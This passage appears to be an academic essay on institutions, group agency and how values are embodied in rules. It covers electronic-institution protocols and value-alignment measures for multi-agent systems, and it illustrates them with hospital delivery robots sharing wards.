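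The last condition excludes mere damage. If an attacker breaks a guard's legs, the injury is a lasting change that a person made to an agent's inner workings, and it will alter how everyone else in the building does their job. But it is not an institution, because nobody thinks it serves the collective order. The word *thought* also admits institutions that fail, such as a useless committee that people believe is useful.

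But the definition does not specify whose belief counts, which affects where its boundary lies. Ants lay scent trails that other ants follow, an example of *stigmergy*, or coordination through signs left in a shared environment. A trail builds up, lasts for a while and, in a biologist's opinion, serves the colony. In their 2015 article, Silva, Pereira and Lima let either an internal or an external observer judge whether a role is functional. If the same applies to institutions in general, only the word *artificial* excludes the ants' trail, and it is hard to see why a path worn by people is artificial but an ants' trail is not. Requiring some members of the group to see the thing as useful would give a clearer boundary and fit Hindriks and Guala's reason for excluding butterflies.

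The condition also excludes too much when applied to norms that have outlived the goal they once served, which Silva and colleagues call mental leftovers. If nobody still thinks such a norm is useful, it fails the definition. Yet people may go on obeying it and frowning at those who don't, and a robot that ignored it would get into trouble. Hodgson's test, based on whether a rule is established and prevalent, handles this case better.

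### Border walls, footpaths, money and speech

Silva and Lima use a wall between two buildings to distinguish physical facts from institutional ones. The wall stops robots that cannot climb, but one of them might later acquire a climbing tool and go over it. If nobody minds, the wall was just part of the surroundings. If the group wants the buildings kept apart, it may respond with a new rule. A border wall already has gates and regulations attached, so a traveller who climbs it has broken a rule even if he gets across. A government can also demolish the wall and keep the border, or abolish the border and leave the wall as an obstacle. The wall is therefore one device for maintaining the border, and knowing about the wall would not be enough for a robot to know about the border.

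The footpath in the park satisfies the 2008 definition once walkers regard it as useful, but not Tummolini and Castelfranchi's, because nobody on the path has any special power or duty. Their definition seems better here, since a strip of bare earth is not a system of rules, roles and expectations. A path can become part of such a system, however, as in England and Wales, where twenty years of uninterrupted public use can make it a legal right of way that the landowner has a duty to leave open.

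Money fits the artefact account well. Under barter, a potter who wants bread has to find a baker who wants pots. With money, she can sell to anyone and buy from the baker later. Silva notes that such *mediated interaction* lets people deal with one another even if they have never met, are in different places or live at different times.

Miller distinguishes technical artefacts, which change the physical world, from institutional ones such as coins, which change things like who owns what. He imagines that Robinson Crusoe makes a tool for opening coconuts but believes it cannot work, and that Friday opens coconuts with it while hallucinating that he has failed. The tool works although neither man believes it does, whereas money, such as Searle's twenty-dollar bill, depends on people accepting it. Money also involves something like a role, though a thin one, because whoever holds a banknote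 has the power to pay with it.

Language is a harder case. It is cumulative and persistent, and learning a language modifies the inner workings of its speakers. But few people consider whether the past tense serves the collective order, so language fits the 2008 definition only if it is enough that they would agree that it does when asked. Ordinary speech also doesn't need anyone in the priest's position, since any competent speaker can use a word. On the 2006 scheme, language looks more like keeping to one side of the road, which is a coordination artefact but not an institution. Yet Hodgson lists language first among his examples of institutions, and a theory built around roles has trouble accounting for an institution that almost everyone takes part in on the same terms.

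### When the artefact is an algorithm

Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida (2023), in the introduction to *Algorithmic Institutionalism*, claim that algorithms can be institutions themselves, as well as change existing ones. An algorithm is an institution to the extent that it frames how people interact and encourages or restricts what they do, with consequences for the collective. A social media platform's rule for ranking posts seems to meet this condition, because it determines what people see first, and people who write posts adapt to what they think it favours.

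The ranking also meets much of the 2008 definition. Engineers build it up through successive changes, and it lasts. It is less clear whether anyone thinks it serves the collective order, because the company may only want people to stay on the platform longer.

In Tummolini and Castelfranchi's terms, the ranking works on a reader much as a wall does, because she sees the posts at the top whether or not she knows they have been sorted. For a writer who has learned that photographs reach more people, it works more like a seat, because he has to understand it to use it. Neither has to recognise a permission or an obligation. Those come from the terms of use and the moderators who apply them. Mendonça and colleagues allow for such layers, treating a platform as a broader institution that contains algorithmic ones. If an institution is a lasting system of rules, roles and expectations, the platform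 qualifies, and the ranking algorithm is better described as one of its parts. An algorithm whose output officials treated as a refusal of asylum would come closer to being an institution, because its output would count as a decision in the way Paul's words count as a marriage.

Mendonça and colleagues also object that such systems usually lack clear means of authorisation and accountability. The idea of collective permission helps explain why this matters. Paul loses his power to marry people when they stop treating him as a priest, but a ranking still determines what a reader sees after she stops believing in it, unless she leaves the platform or finds a way to turn the ranking off.

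### Who gains from the arrangement

Institutions distribute power and gains as well as coordinating people. A ranking of posts, for example, favours some posts over others. In *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), the political scientist Jack Knight argued that social institutions are mostly by-products of conflicts over who gets what, and that collective benefits do not explain the form they take.

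For example, the conflict can arise when two villages, East and West, share a harbour and need a rule for who unloads first. The village that goes first earns 4 and the other earns 2. If each insists on going first, neither can use the harbour. East can then earn 1.5 elsewhere, while West earns nothing.

Each village gets 2 by giving in. Suppose East thinks West will hold out with probability *q*. If East holds out, it can expect 4(1 − *q*) + 1.5*q*, which is more than 2 as long as *q* is below 0.8. West has nothing to fall back on, so if it thinks East will hold out with probability *q*, it can expect only 4(1 − *q*) from holding out, which is more than 2 only while *q* is below 0.5. East can therefore hold out at values of *q* where West would give in, and the rule will probably favour East. Once the rule exists, neither village gains by breaking it alone.

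The harbour rule is still a coordination artefact, because it lets both villages land their fish and leaves both better off than they would be without a rule. Knight's objection is compatible with the claim that institutions coordinate, but it undermines the further claim that a group has a particular institution *because* it serves the group, since East's other income explains the choice of rule better. The term "collective permission" should not suggest that everyone agreed freely. West lets East go first because West would lose more from a dispute. Roversi similarly argues in *Facets of Power* that legal institutions intertwine normative power, such as a right, with causal power over what people can do, and that a theory which separates the two explains these institutions poorly.

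Designers of machines face the same issue on a smaller scale. For example, a rule that gives delivery robots priority in a hospital corridor may prevent every collision, but it does so by making nurses wait.

### What the coordination is for

Even a fair arrangement would need a purpose beyond keeping people out of one another's way. Miller defends a *teleological* account of institutions, which defines them by their ends. On his view, people who act jointly have a collective end, which each pursues and which they bring about through their combined actions. A hospital exists to treat patients, and coordinating its staff is a means to that end. Castelfranchi reached a similar position in 2014, writing that these tools are "not only for coordination but for achieving something".

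Some institutions achieve little beyond coordination. Keeping to the left, for example, coordinates traffic by preventing collisions and does little else. A hospital has to achieve much more. Porters, nurses and robots might move through a ward without ever obstructing one another, yet deliver the drugs an hour late. A designer who measured only congestion would miss the delay and judge the arrangement a success.

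The idea of an artefact can accommodate this objection, because tools have purposes. A full description of an institution must then include what its members are trying to achieve as well as how it fits their actions together. Silva and colleagues allow for this in their 2008 scheme by recording the collective goal that each institution is thought to serve and the activities it supports. The scheme lists separately the goals of the customer who ordered the system and the designer who built it, which can conflict with the collective goal. For example, a hospital's managers might order delivery robots to cut costs, while the people on the ward see the robots' rules as a way of getting drugs to patients on time.

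## Whether a collective can have values of its own

The managers who want cheaper deliveries and the nurses who want punctual ones could each say that the robots serve the hospital's values. Both could be right, because people use "the values of an institution" to mean at least four different things.

### One hospital and its patients' sleep

A hospital can be connected to a value, such as its patients' sleep, in several ways. Its members may *hold* the value, as when nearly every nurse wants patients to sleep well. The hospital may *declare* it, with a line on its website about rest and healing. Its rules may *embody* it, if somebody wrote them to keep the wards quiet at night and they tend to do so. And the hospital may *pursue* it as an organisation, if its board adopts better sleep as a goal, pays for it and tries something else when patients keep waking up.

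Each of these can exist without the others. Suppose the nurses care about patients' sleep and the hospital's website praises it, but an old rule requires full drug cupboards before the morning round, so the robots deliver at three in the morning and wake patients. The board is trying to shorten the average stay and isn't trying to prevent this.

A few years later, the reverse could be true. The board has made sleep a goal and banned night deliveries, and the wards are quiet. But the line on the website disappeared in a redesign, and the nurses who cared about sleep have left. Their replacements keep the noise down only because their contracts require it.

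It is fairly clear how people can hold or publish values. Philosophers disagree much more about whether an organisation can itself pursue anything, and about what it takes for a rule to embody a value.

### Three judges and a contract

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best-known argument that organisations can be agents. Their argument relies on a puzzle about courts that Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call the *doctrinal paradox*.

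Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if he did a certain thing and had a contractual obligation not to do it. The judges vote as follows.

| | Did he do it? | Was he obliged not to? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

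Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the court counts votes on the conclusion, the defendant wins two to one. If it uses what Pettit (2003) calls the *premise-centred procedure*, the judges vote on each premise and the court applies the law to the results. The defendant then loses, although two of the three judges think he should win. Kornhauser and Sager point out that the choice of procedure makes no difference in most cases, but in a case like this it decides the outcome.

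The hospital would have the same problem if a committee of three had to approve night deliveries whenever the deliveries were both safe and necessary. One member might think they were safe and necessary, another that they were safe but unnecessary, and the third that they were necessary but unsafe.

A better voting system would not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when a group has to judge logically connected propositions like these, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions:

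- it works for every combination of consistent opinions that the members might hold;
- it treats all the members alike;
- it settles each proposition only by what the members think about that proposition, and by the same standard for each;
- it always produces a complete and consistent set of judgements.

Every solution violates at least one condition. A chairman who decides everything will be consistent, but the other members' opinions no longer count. If the judges had to be unanimous, the court in the table could not answer any of its three questions. The premise-centred procedure violates the third condition, because the court's answer on liability no longer depends on what the judges think about liability.

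### From consistent judgements to an agent

List and Pettit take an agent to be something that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. A group can't do this well over a long period if its decisions contradict one another.

Suppose the hospital's board votes in January not to borrow and in March to build a children's ward. In June it has to decide whether to cut other spending, which is the only other way to pay for the ward. Anna wants to build the ward and pay for it with cuts. Carla wants to build it and pay for it by borrowing. Ben opposes the ward, the cuts and the borrowing. There is a majority against borrowing (Anna and Ben), a majority for building (Anna and Carla) and a majority against cuts (Ben and Carla). The board cannot follow all three majorities, so whatever policy it adopts, most of its members will oppose some part of it.

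List and Pettit conclude that a group agent's attitudes can differ from those of most of its members. They don't think this requires a mysterious extra mind, because the group's attitudes still depend entirely on its members' contributions and how its procedures combine them.

The judges' example shows that an organised group can be committed to a conclusion that most of its members reject, but nothing in the table shows that the group has values. A court can answer questions without pursuing any goal. The board comes closer to having values, since it votes on what to do as well as on what is true.

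But an aim is different from a value. The hospital may aim at shorter stays only because the government pays for them. A collective could have a value of its own in the sense that it uses something as a standard for judging its own conduct. It would be more natural to say that the hospital values sleep, for example, if its procedures obliged the board to reconsider any decision that wakes patients, even when nobody outside complains and most of the board would rather leave the matter alone.

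Responsibility requires more than aims. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a critical comment on List's later work, reports that he requires a responsible agent to be able to make normative judgements and respond to them, to have access to the relevant knowledge, and to control what it does. A hospital might meet all of these conditions, but voting patterns cannot show that it does. If night deliveries injure somebody, the votes also don't settle how to divide the blame between the hospital, the member who wanted the deliveries, and the two who opposed them but each voted for one of the premises.

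### The individualist's objection

An individualist can answer that the table contains only three judges and a rule for counting. Once we know the votes and the rule, we know the verdict, so "the court decided" is just a shorter way of describing what the judges did.

List and Pettit accept that the verdict depends on the judges, but they argue that talking about the group often explains and predicts more than talking about its members. A builder who wants to know whether the hospital will pay for the children's ward would learn little by asking each board member whether the ward was a good idea. The builder would learn more from knowing that the hospital has committed itself and usually keeps its commitments, which could be true under many different combinations of individual opinions.

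This reply shows that treating the hospital as an agent is useful. The individualist can agree, as Hodgson accepts modelling a firm as a single player, and still deny that the hospital is an agent.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* challenges List and Pettit with a first empirical test of the claim that such voting puzzles commit social science to group minds. It finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. The results hint that people expect a different degree of rationality from individuals than from majority voting. On this reading, the theory of how to combine judgements is about designing institutions, not about what kinds of thing exist. One test can't settle whether groups have minds, but this one weakens the inference from the judges' table to group minds. The more modest conclusion still holds, because the vote count does not depend on what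 anyone expects of groups.

An individualist might also deny that groups need to be consistent. A court can publish its judges' votes on each issue alongside the outcome, so that later courts can use both. This is harder for an organisation that has to act. The hospital can record a divided opinion about night deliveries, but it still has to decide whether to run the robots.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

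*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares organisations with AI systems. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* summarises the main parallel: both can act on representations and goals in ways that nobody can fully trace to particular people's decisions. For example, a diagnostic tool that keeps learning from patients may give diagnoses its developers could not have predicted.

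List worries that companies and machines can both leave a *responsibility gap*. This happens when one of them does something for which a human would be responsible, such as misdiagnosing a patient, but it would be unfair to hold anyone fully responsible. The law reduces the gap for companies by making the company itself answerable. List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have engineered it to function as a moral agent or somebody has agreed to take on the liability.

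The comment argues that the parallel fails when we ask who that somebody should be. A hospital is made up of its members, and its board members have accepted particular duties and can change what the hospital does. A diagnostic tool has no members, its programmers may lose touch with it once it is on the market, and a hospital that buys it may not notice every change in how it behaves. Nobody therefore has the duties and control over the tool that a board member has over the hospital. If the company that developed the tool pays for the harm, this is ordinary corporate responsibility, which doesn't depend on the idea that the machine is an agent.

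The comment also argues that it is unjust to impose full liability on people who, by assumption, are not fully responsible. For medicine, it suggests no-fault insurance, which would compensate injured patients without blaming anyone. It warns that requiring AI to be moral could keep out tools that make fewer mistakes than doctors. The doubts it raises about building such AI predate today's language models, but its arguments about liability do not depend on those doubts.

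The charge of injustice is the least convincing of these points. List also argues that strict liability would give developers a reason to build safer systems, and this applies whether or not they are to blame. The lack of members is a more serious problem for the comparison. A diagnostic tool has nobody inside it comparable to a hospital's staff, whose values can limit what the hospital does because they can refuse an order, argue with the board or resign.

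Some organisations now combine people and AI systems, and philosophers have begun to discuss them as a distinct case. The programme for the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a mixed group agent can be blameworthy.

### Values in devices and rules

On the account that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2020, a rule can embody a value without having beliefs or goals. He started with devices. A device embodies a value if its designers made it to serve that value and, because they did, using it properly tends to serve the value. By "value" he means something that people have reason to favour, whether or not they do.

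On this account, a sea dike embodies safety because engineers designed it to prevent floods and it does so. A badly designed pacemaker lacks *conduciveness*, the tendency to bring the value about, because it does not improve patients' lives as its designers intended. A bread knife could be used to kill, but it does not embody killing because its makers intended it for cutting bread.

Van de Poel also distinguishes embodied values from those that designers merely intend and those that people realise in practice. This distinction helps to locate a fault. If a hospital's rule about quiet at night would work but the night staff ignore it, the hospital has to change what the staff do, but if patients wake up even when everyone follows the rule, the hospital has to change the rule. One bad night would not show that either had failed, just as one crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe.

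He applies the same two conditions to institutions, by which he means rules. A rule is conducive to a value if the value is achieved when everyone concerned follows the rule in appropriate circumstances. People and machines need to be treated differently.

| Part of the system | Can it embody values? | Can it put values into other things? | Can it adapt by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, such as a drug cupboard | Yes | No | No |
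| Institution, such as a rule about quiet | Yes | No | No |
| Human agent, such as a nurse | No, but she can have values | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial agent, such as a delivery robot | Yes | No | Yes |

Van de Poel thinks it would be a category mistake to say that a nurse embodies a value, because nobody designed her. A robot has designers, so it can embody a value, but because it adapts, it can also *disembody* that value. A robot built to move quietly might learn to take corners fast to finish sooner, and start waking people up. Van de Poel therefore recommends that people keep monitoring and redesigning such systems. He also suggests putting values both into artificial agents and into the coded rules that govern how they interact, which he calls *technical norms*. Designers could prevent the agents from altering some of those rules.

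A system can embody a value even if some of its parts do not, as long as it serves the value because of parts that people designed for that purpose. For example, a hospital could embody a concern for sleep through its night rules, even if nobody thought about sleep when choosing the lifts.

The most doubtful claim in the table is that artificial agents cannot put values into other things. Van de Poel argues that they cannot because they have no intentions, while List holds that a sufficiently autonomous AI system does. If List is right, a language-model agent that writes a rule for other agents could satisfy the design condition itself. If van de Poel is right, any value in that rule has to come from the people who built or instructed the agent, however little they knew about the rule.

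### Rules that work by luck and rules that backfire

Suppose the hospital charges its robots between ten at night and six in the morning because electricity is cheap then. The wards become quieter and patients sleep better. On van de Poel's account, the charging rule still does not embody a concern for sleep, because nobody designed it to help patients sleep.

Patients sleep equally well either way, but the distinction matters once electricity becomes cheaper during the day. Managers who care only about the bill will move charging to the day, and the robots will be back on the wards at night. But suppose a ward sister had noticed the benefit and the board had decided to keep the rule for the patients' sake. Van de Poel would count this as a redesign, even if the wording stayed the same. The rule would now embody the value, and the board would have a reason to keep it after the price changed.

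The case is less clear when a committee has no single intention. All three members might vote for the charging hours, one to save money, another to help patients sleep and the third to keep the robots away from the cleaners. They agree on the rule, but no purpose has a majority. Under Van de Poel's definition, it is unclear whether the committee designed the rule for sleep. One possible answer, based on the idea of a group agent, is to look at the purpose the committee adopted under its own procedure. If it adopted none, only its members had purposes.

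Unintended harm is harder for the account. Van de Poel discusses a recommender system that its designers built to serve customers but that regularly traps them in filter bubbles. In his view, the system fails to embody certain good values rather than embodying bad ones, and its designers acquire a duty to change it once the harm keeps occurring. He keeps the condition of intention because otherwise every possible misuse would count, including murder with a bread knife. One could also exclude the knife by saying that a device embodies whatever it regularly brings about in ordinary use, since bread knives rarely kill anyone in ordinary use, whereas the recommender does its damage while working normally. But the charging rule would then embody a concern for sleep that nobody at the hospital had.

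Other rules defeat their own purpose. Suppose the hospital wants to shorten waiting times and requires staff to see every emergency patient within four hours of arrival at the door. When the department is full, staff keep patients outside in ambulances so the clock does not start. They follow the rule exactly, and patients wait as long as before. The rule has the right intention behind it but is not conducive to its purpose, so, like the pacemaker, it does not embody the value.

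Now suppose the hospital tries to improve safety by requiring nurses to report their own mistakes, and disciplines those who make them. Frightened nurses stop reporting, and the same mistakes happen again. Van de Poel tests a rule by considering what would happen if everyone followed it. The hospital would then learn about its mistakes, so the rule seems to pass. He allows that a rule can embody a value that people fail to realise because too few of them comply, but here the rule's own penalty causes the evasion. It seems better to count such a predictable reaction as part of how the rule works, and to say that a rule embodies a value only if it tends to serve that value in use. Applying the test then requires facts about incentives as well as the text of the rule.

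Passing even this stricter test would show only that a rule serves a value, and not that the right people chose the value.

### Why a mission statement proves little

The website's line about rest and healing is also meant to serve a purpose, though perhaps not the stated one. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's formal structure from its daily work. The formal structure is a blueprint that lists departments, positions and programmes and links them through stated goals. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations often adopt such structures because governments, courts, insurers and the public expect them to, whereas earlier theories assumed that organisations adopt them to coordinate work efficiently.

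A company with a safety department looks responsible whether or not the department prevents any accidents, while a company without one can be accused of negligence. Meyer and Rowan make a similar point about economic forecasts, which can reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes them. An organisation that has the expected features gains legitimacy, which brings it money and a better chance of survival.

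These features can get in the way of the work. General rules do not suit every patient, and rules from different authorities conflict. Close inspection would expose these problems, so organisations tend to *decouple* the structure from the work. They keep the structure, delegate the work to professionals and let inspection become ceremonial. Everyone assumes that the others are acting in good faith. According to Meyer and Rowan, hospitals define their job as treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore information about cure rates.

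Meyer and Rowan support this thesis with examples but did not measure how common decoupling is. Many hospitals now have to publish figures on patient outcomes, so the remark about cure rates may describe 1977 better than the present. But their explanation of why organisations make such declarations still weakens a mission statement as evidence, because if funders and the public expect every hospital to say that it cares about rest, hospitals that do not care will say it too.

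Suppose, for illustration, that half of all hospitals make a real effort to protect sleep, and that 95 per cent of these mention rest on their websites, as do 90 per cent of the others. Among hospitals that mention rest, the share making a real effort is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent, up from 50 per cent among all hospitals. Now suppose that half of the hospitals making an effort publish monthly counts of how often patients wake, including the bad months, and that only a tenth of the others do. The probability that a hospital publishing these counts is making a real effort is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. The counts are better evidence than the website because a hospital that did not care about sleep would seldom take the trouble to publish them or risk the embarrassment.

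A mission statement can still have effects. A patient may quote it in a complaint, and a nurse may use it in an argument with her manager. Meyer and Rowan do not regard the displays of good faith as fraudulent, because they think people who commit themselves to the public version of an organisation also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, sometimes by breaking the organisation's rules.

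Practice can therefore be better than the formal structure as well as worse. Nurses might break the old rule about drug cupboards by quietly switching the robot off at midnight and fetching the drugs themselves before the morning round, which would let the patients sleep. A new robot that reported every interruption to the managers would make the hospital follow its rules more closely, but it would probably wake the patients again.

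## Turning values into norms, roles and protocols

A robot that follows a hospital's rules to the letter will follow the bad ones too. Nurses can work around a bad rule because they understand what patients need, and a robot's designers have to put enough of that understanding into its instructions. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to turn a value into such instructions. None of them works by deduction, so at every step someone makes a choice that the value leaves open.

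### Values, norms and requirements

In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), van de Poel described a *values hierarchy*, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Designers work down from values, making each layer more specific than the last. To see what a requirement is for, a reader can trace it back up to a norm and then to a value.

Van de Poel distinguishes *conceptualisation*, which clarifies what a value means in general, from *specification*, which makes it definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context. In his slides on the website of KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, he moves from sustainability to justice between generations before reaching anything an engineer could build. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, applies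 the hierarchy to autonomy. One norm is not to steer users' decisions, and one requirement is that the system always shows the available options. The guide describes moving between layers as translation, not deduction.

Delft Design for Values (2018) cites Van de Poel's example of a system for keeping chickens. Hens need somewhere to perch, and European Union law requires at least 15 centimetres of perch per hen. To get that figure from the meaning of "welfare", someone has to study hens and decide how much comfort is enough.

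### From the law to a procedure

Javier Vázquez-Salceda, a computer scientist in Barcelona, faced the same difficulty with laws. His HARMONIA framework, the subject of *The Role of Norms and Electronic Institutions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), connects four levels: values, norms, rules and procedures.

Laws are often vague on purpose. Vázquez-Salceda (2005), in *From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour*, cites Spanish rules on organ transplants, which require a living donor to consent but do not define consent. Hospitals can therefore start accepting electronic signatures without a change in the law. People can work with a vague rule like this, but someone has to define consent before a program can apply it.

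Writing a norm in formal logic does not show how to apply it in a program. A ban on age discrimination in choosing who receives an organ might become F(discriminate(x, y, age)), where F means "forbidden". But a program is unlikely to have an action called "discriminate". It may have a formula for ranking patients, and somebody must decide which formulas discriminate. For example, a formula based on expected years of life after the operation need not mention age, but it will usually favour the young.

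Vázquez-Salceda finds three kinds of norm in such regulations. Some define terms, such as who counts as the "administrator" of a criminal register. Others break an action into steps. The rest oblige, permit or forbid actions, and he considers these the hard ones to implement.

Suppose two hospital wards share one delivery robot. The North ward is next to the pharmacy, and the South ward is at the far end of the building. A program called the dispatcher decides where the robot goes next, and the hospital wants both wards to have fair access. The table combines van de Poel's layers with Vázquez-Salceda's.

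| Level | What the designers write | What the value did not decide for them |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fair access to the robot | Putting fairness ahead of making the most deliveries |
| Concept | Patients with equal need wait equally long | Comparing waits instead of the number of trips each ward gets |
| Norms | The dispatcher must serve urgent requests first and must not favour the nearer ward | Letting need override order of arrival |
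| Requirement | Over a week, the wards' average waits for routine deliveries differ by at most five minutes | Using averages, a week and five minutes |
| Rule | A request is urgent if the drug is on the pharmacy's list | Going by the drug instead of the patient, and letting the pharmacy write the list |
| Procedure | Send urgent requests in order of arrival, then alternate between the wards | Alternating instead of sending the oldest request first |

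Some of these choices look like technical details but affect patients a good deal. Suppose North gets ten routine deliveries in a week, each after 15 minutes, while South gets nine after 5 minutes and one after 105. Both wards average 15 minutes, so the robot meets the requirement despite the one very long wait in South. A limit on the longest wait would rule this out, but then a single broken lift could make the robot fail the requirement for the whole week.

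The levels are still useful because they record why each instruction exists. If a new law defined urgency by the patient's condition, the designers could use the levels to find which rules and procedures to change. Vázquez-Salceda also wants agents to trace procedures back to norms when something unexpected happens. If the lift to South ward fails, a dispatcher that has only the procedure will keep alternating between the wards and delay both, whereas one that can also consult the norm could serve North until the lift works again.

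### Roles, scenes and messages

These procedures assume that wards, robot and pharmacy interact in an orderly way. Marc Esteva, Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and their colleagues developed *electronic institutions* to keep interactions between software agents orderly. ISLANDER is a tool for specifying such an institution, and AMELI is the platform that runs it. *Communicating Open Systems* (2012), by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, gives a full formal account of electronic institutions, using a Spanish fish market as an example.

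An electronic institution divides an activity into *scenes*, which are group meetings with a protocol that determines who may say what, and when. The protocol refers to roles, so any agent with the role of buyer can bid, and several auctions can run at once. Links between scenes determine where an agent may go next. For example, a buyer has to register before entering an auction. Within these rules, each agent decides for itself what to bid and when to speak, which suits systems whose agents come from different developers.

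The shared robot could have four scenes.

| Scene | Roles | Permitted messages | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Ward, dispatcher | The ward asks for an item, as routine or urgent; the dispatcher accepts or refuses | An accepted request joins the queue |
| Queue | Wards, dispatcher | The dispatcher announces the order; a ward withdraws or gives its turn to the other | The first request goes to delivery |
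| Delivery | Carrier, ward | The carrier announces its arrival; the ward confirms receipt or reports a fault | An urgent request goes to review; a routine one is closed |
| Review | Pharmacist, ward | The ward explains the urgency; the pharmacist accepts or rejects the explanation | The ward can make new requests as usual, or with a penalty |

The designers also made other choices that did not follow from fairness. They let a ward give away its turn, which treats priority as a transferable right, but a senior nurse on one ward might pressure a junior nurse on the other to give up a turn. They gave the pharmacist the final decision on urgency. They also called one role "carrier" instead of "robot", so that a porter can fill it when the robot breaks down.

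Agents in an electronic institution interact only through messages, which stand in for physical actions. d'Inverno and colleagues compare this to chess by post, where announcing a move is enough to make it. But a busy nurse may confirm receipt of a delivery while the box is still on the robot, and the institution would then record a delivery that had not happened. The confirmation needs a physical check, such as a sensor in the robot's tray.

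### Blocking an action or penalising it

Vázquez-Salceda's language for norms combines the words OBLIGED, PERMITTED and FORBIDDEN with conditions and deadlines. A norm against false claims of urgency might read:

`FORBIDDEN((ward DO request(item, urgent)) IF unlisted(item))`

The hospital could implement this by *regimentation*, which makes a forbidden action impossible. For example, the request form would reject the word "urgent" for any drug not on the list. The hospital could instead use *enforcement*, which leaves the action possible but attaches consequences to it, as in the review scene.

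Vázquez-Salceda points out that prevention requires full control over the agent concerned. Where designers lack that control, the system has to detect that a norm applies, detect the violation and respond. In his account, responses include *repairs* as well as sanctions. If South ward jumps the queue with a false claim, the system sanctions South, and the repair might be to send the robot straight to North.

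Regimentation fails when an action is outside the designers' control. The form can reject a message, but it cannot stop a nurse from taking another ward's box off the robot in the corridor. Regimentation also fails when the rule is wrong for the case. If a patient has a rare reaction and needs a drug that nobody thought to list, the form will reject a request that the pharmacist would have approved. Vázquez-Salceda accepts that violations can sometimes help the system as a whole.

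Enforcement fails when detection is too rare or the penalty too small. Ostrom's condition for the canal assumed that somebody would notice a breach. If the chance of detection is *p*, a ward has reason to comply only when *C* > *B* − *pS*. Suppose a false claim saves a ward 20 minutes, but a ward that is caught has to wait an extra 60 minutes later. The ward gains from false claims as long as 60*p* is less than 20, so the pharmacist has to catch more than a third of them to deter it. Even that rate will not deter staff if the penalty falls on the next shift. Penalties may also have no effect on a software agent unless its developers built it to avoid them, and they cannot undo irreversible harm.

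Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, suggest treating regimentation as the extreme case of enforcement, in which detection is certain. This is convenient in a simulation but loses the distinction between penalising a violation and preventing it. If the penalty were only 10 minutes, a ward certain of being caught would still gain by lying, but it would gain nothing if the form rejected the request.

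Enforcement seems better for urgent requests, because a wrong refusal could harm a patient, while a false claim usually means only a short wait for the other ward. The balance of harms is different for a compartment that holds morphine, so a lock makes more sense there than a review.

### Scoring a norm by its results

None of this tells the designers whether alternating between wards is fairer than some other procedure. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, propose a way to calculate it. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A value is then a preference over changes of state. For a given agent and value, Prf(*s*, *s*′) is a number between −1 and 1 that says how much better or worse the new state *s*′ is than the old state *s*. A norm changes which states the actions lead to. To find out how well a norm is aligned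 with a value, one samples many paths through the world with the norm in force:

alignment = sum of the preferences for every step on every sampled path ÷ total number of steps

Suppose both wards request one routine delivery in each round. The ward the robot serves first waits 10 minutes, and the other waits 30. A state records each ward's total wait so far. The measure of unfairness is the relative gap, which is the difference between the two totals divided by the larger one. It is defined as zero at the start. The preference for a step is the gap before the step minus the gap after it.

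Under alternation, North goes first and the totals become 10 and 30, a gap of 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67. The preference for this step is 0 − 0.67 = −0.67. In the second round South goes first, both totals reach 40, and the gap disappears, so the preference is 0.67. The average over the two steps is 0. The table compares this with two other norms, counting every possible path once.

| Norm | Total waits after two rounds (North, South) | Average final gap | Alignment |
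|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer ward first | 20, 60 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Toss a coin each round | 20, 60 or 40, 40 or 40, 40 or 60, 20 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Alternate | 40, 40 | 0 | 0 |

Alternation scores best, as one would hope, but the measure has two weaknesses. First, a norm that made both wards wait an hour every time would also score 0. Second, because each step subtracts the new gap from the old one, the intermediate gaps cancel and only the first and last affect the score. A year in which South waited longer for six months and North for the next six could therefore score as well as a year of equal waits. Sierra and colleagues suggest that the variance of the preferences could distinguish a fluctuating path from a steady one.

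Their own example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with taxes. Two cooperators earn 6 each, two defectors earn 3 each, and a lone defector earns 9 while the other player gets nothing. One norm imposes no tax, another takes a third of all gains, and an incremental tax takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9 and nothing from smaller gains. In 20,000 sampled games of ten rounds each, the players choose at random from the actions open to them.

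The best norm depends on what "equality" means to the agent. For an agent who wants a smaller relative gap, the incremental tax is best whenever one player's action is fixed. The flat tax ranks equal to no tax because it shrinks both players' gains in the same proportion. An agent who wants equality only if it doesn't reduce his own gain usually has no preference among the three. An agent who cares only about his own gain, and always cooperates against a player whose action varies, does best with no tax.

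The incremental tax leaves two cooperators with 3 each, the same as two defectors keep, so it removes the whole benefit of cooperating. The measure of equality does not capture this loss. Real players might react to it, unlike random ones. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that treating all transitions as equally likely is unrealistic and leave its effects for later work.

### A search for the best tax code

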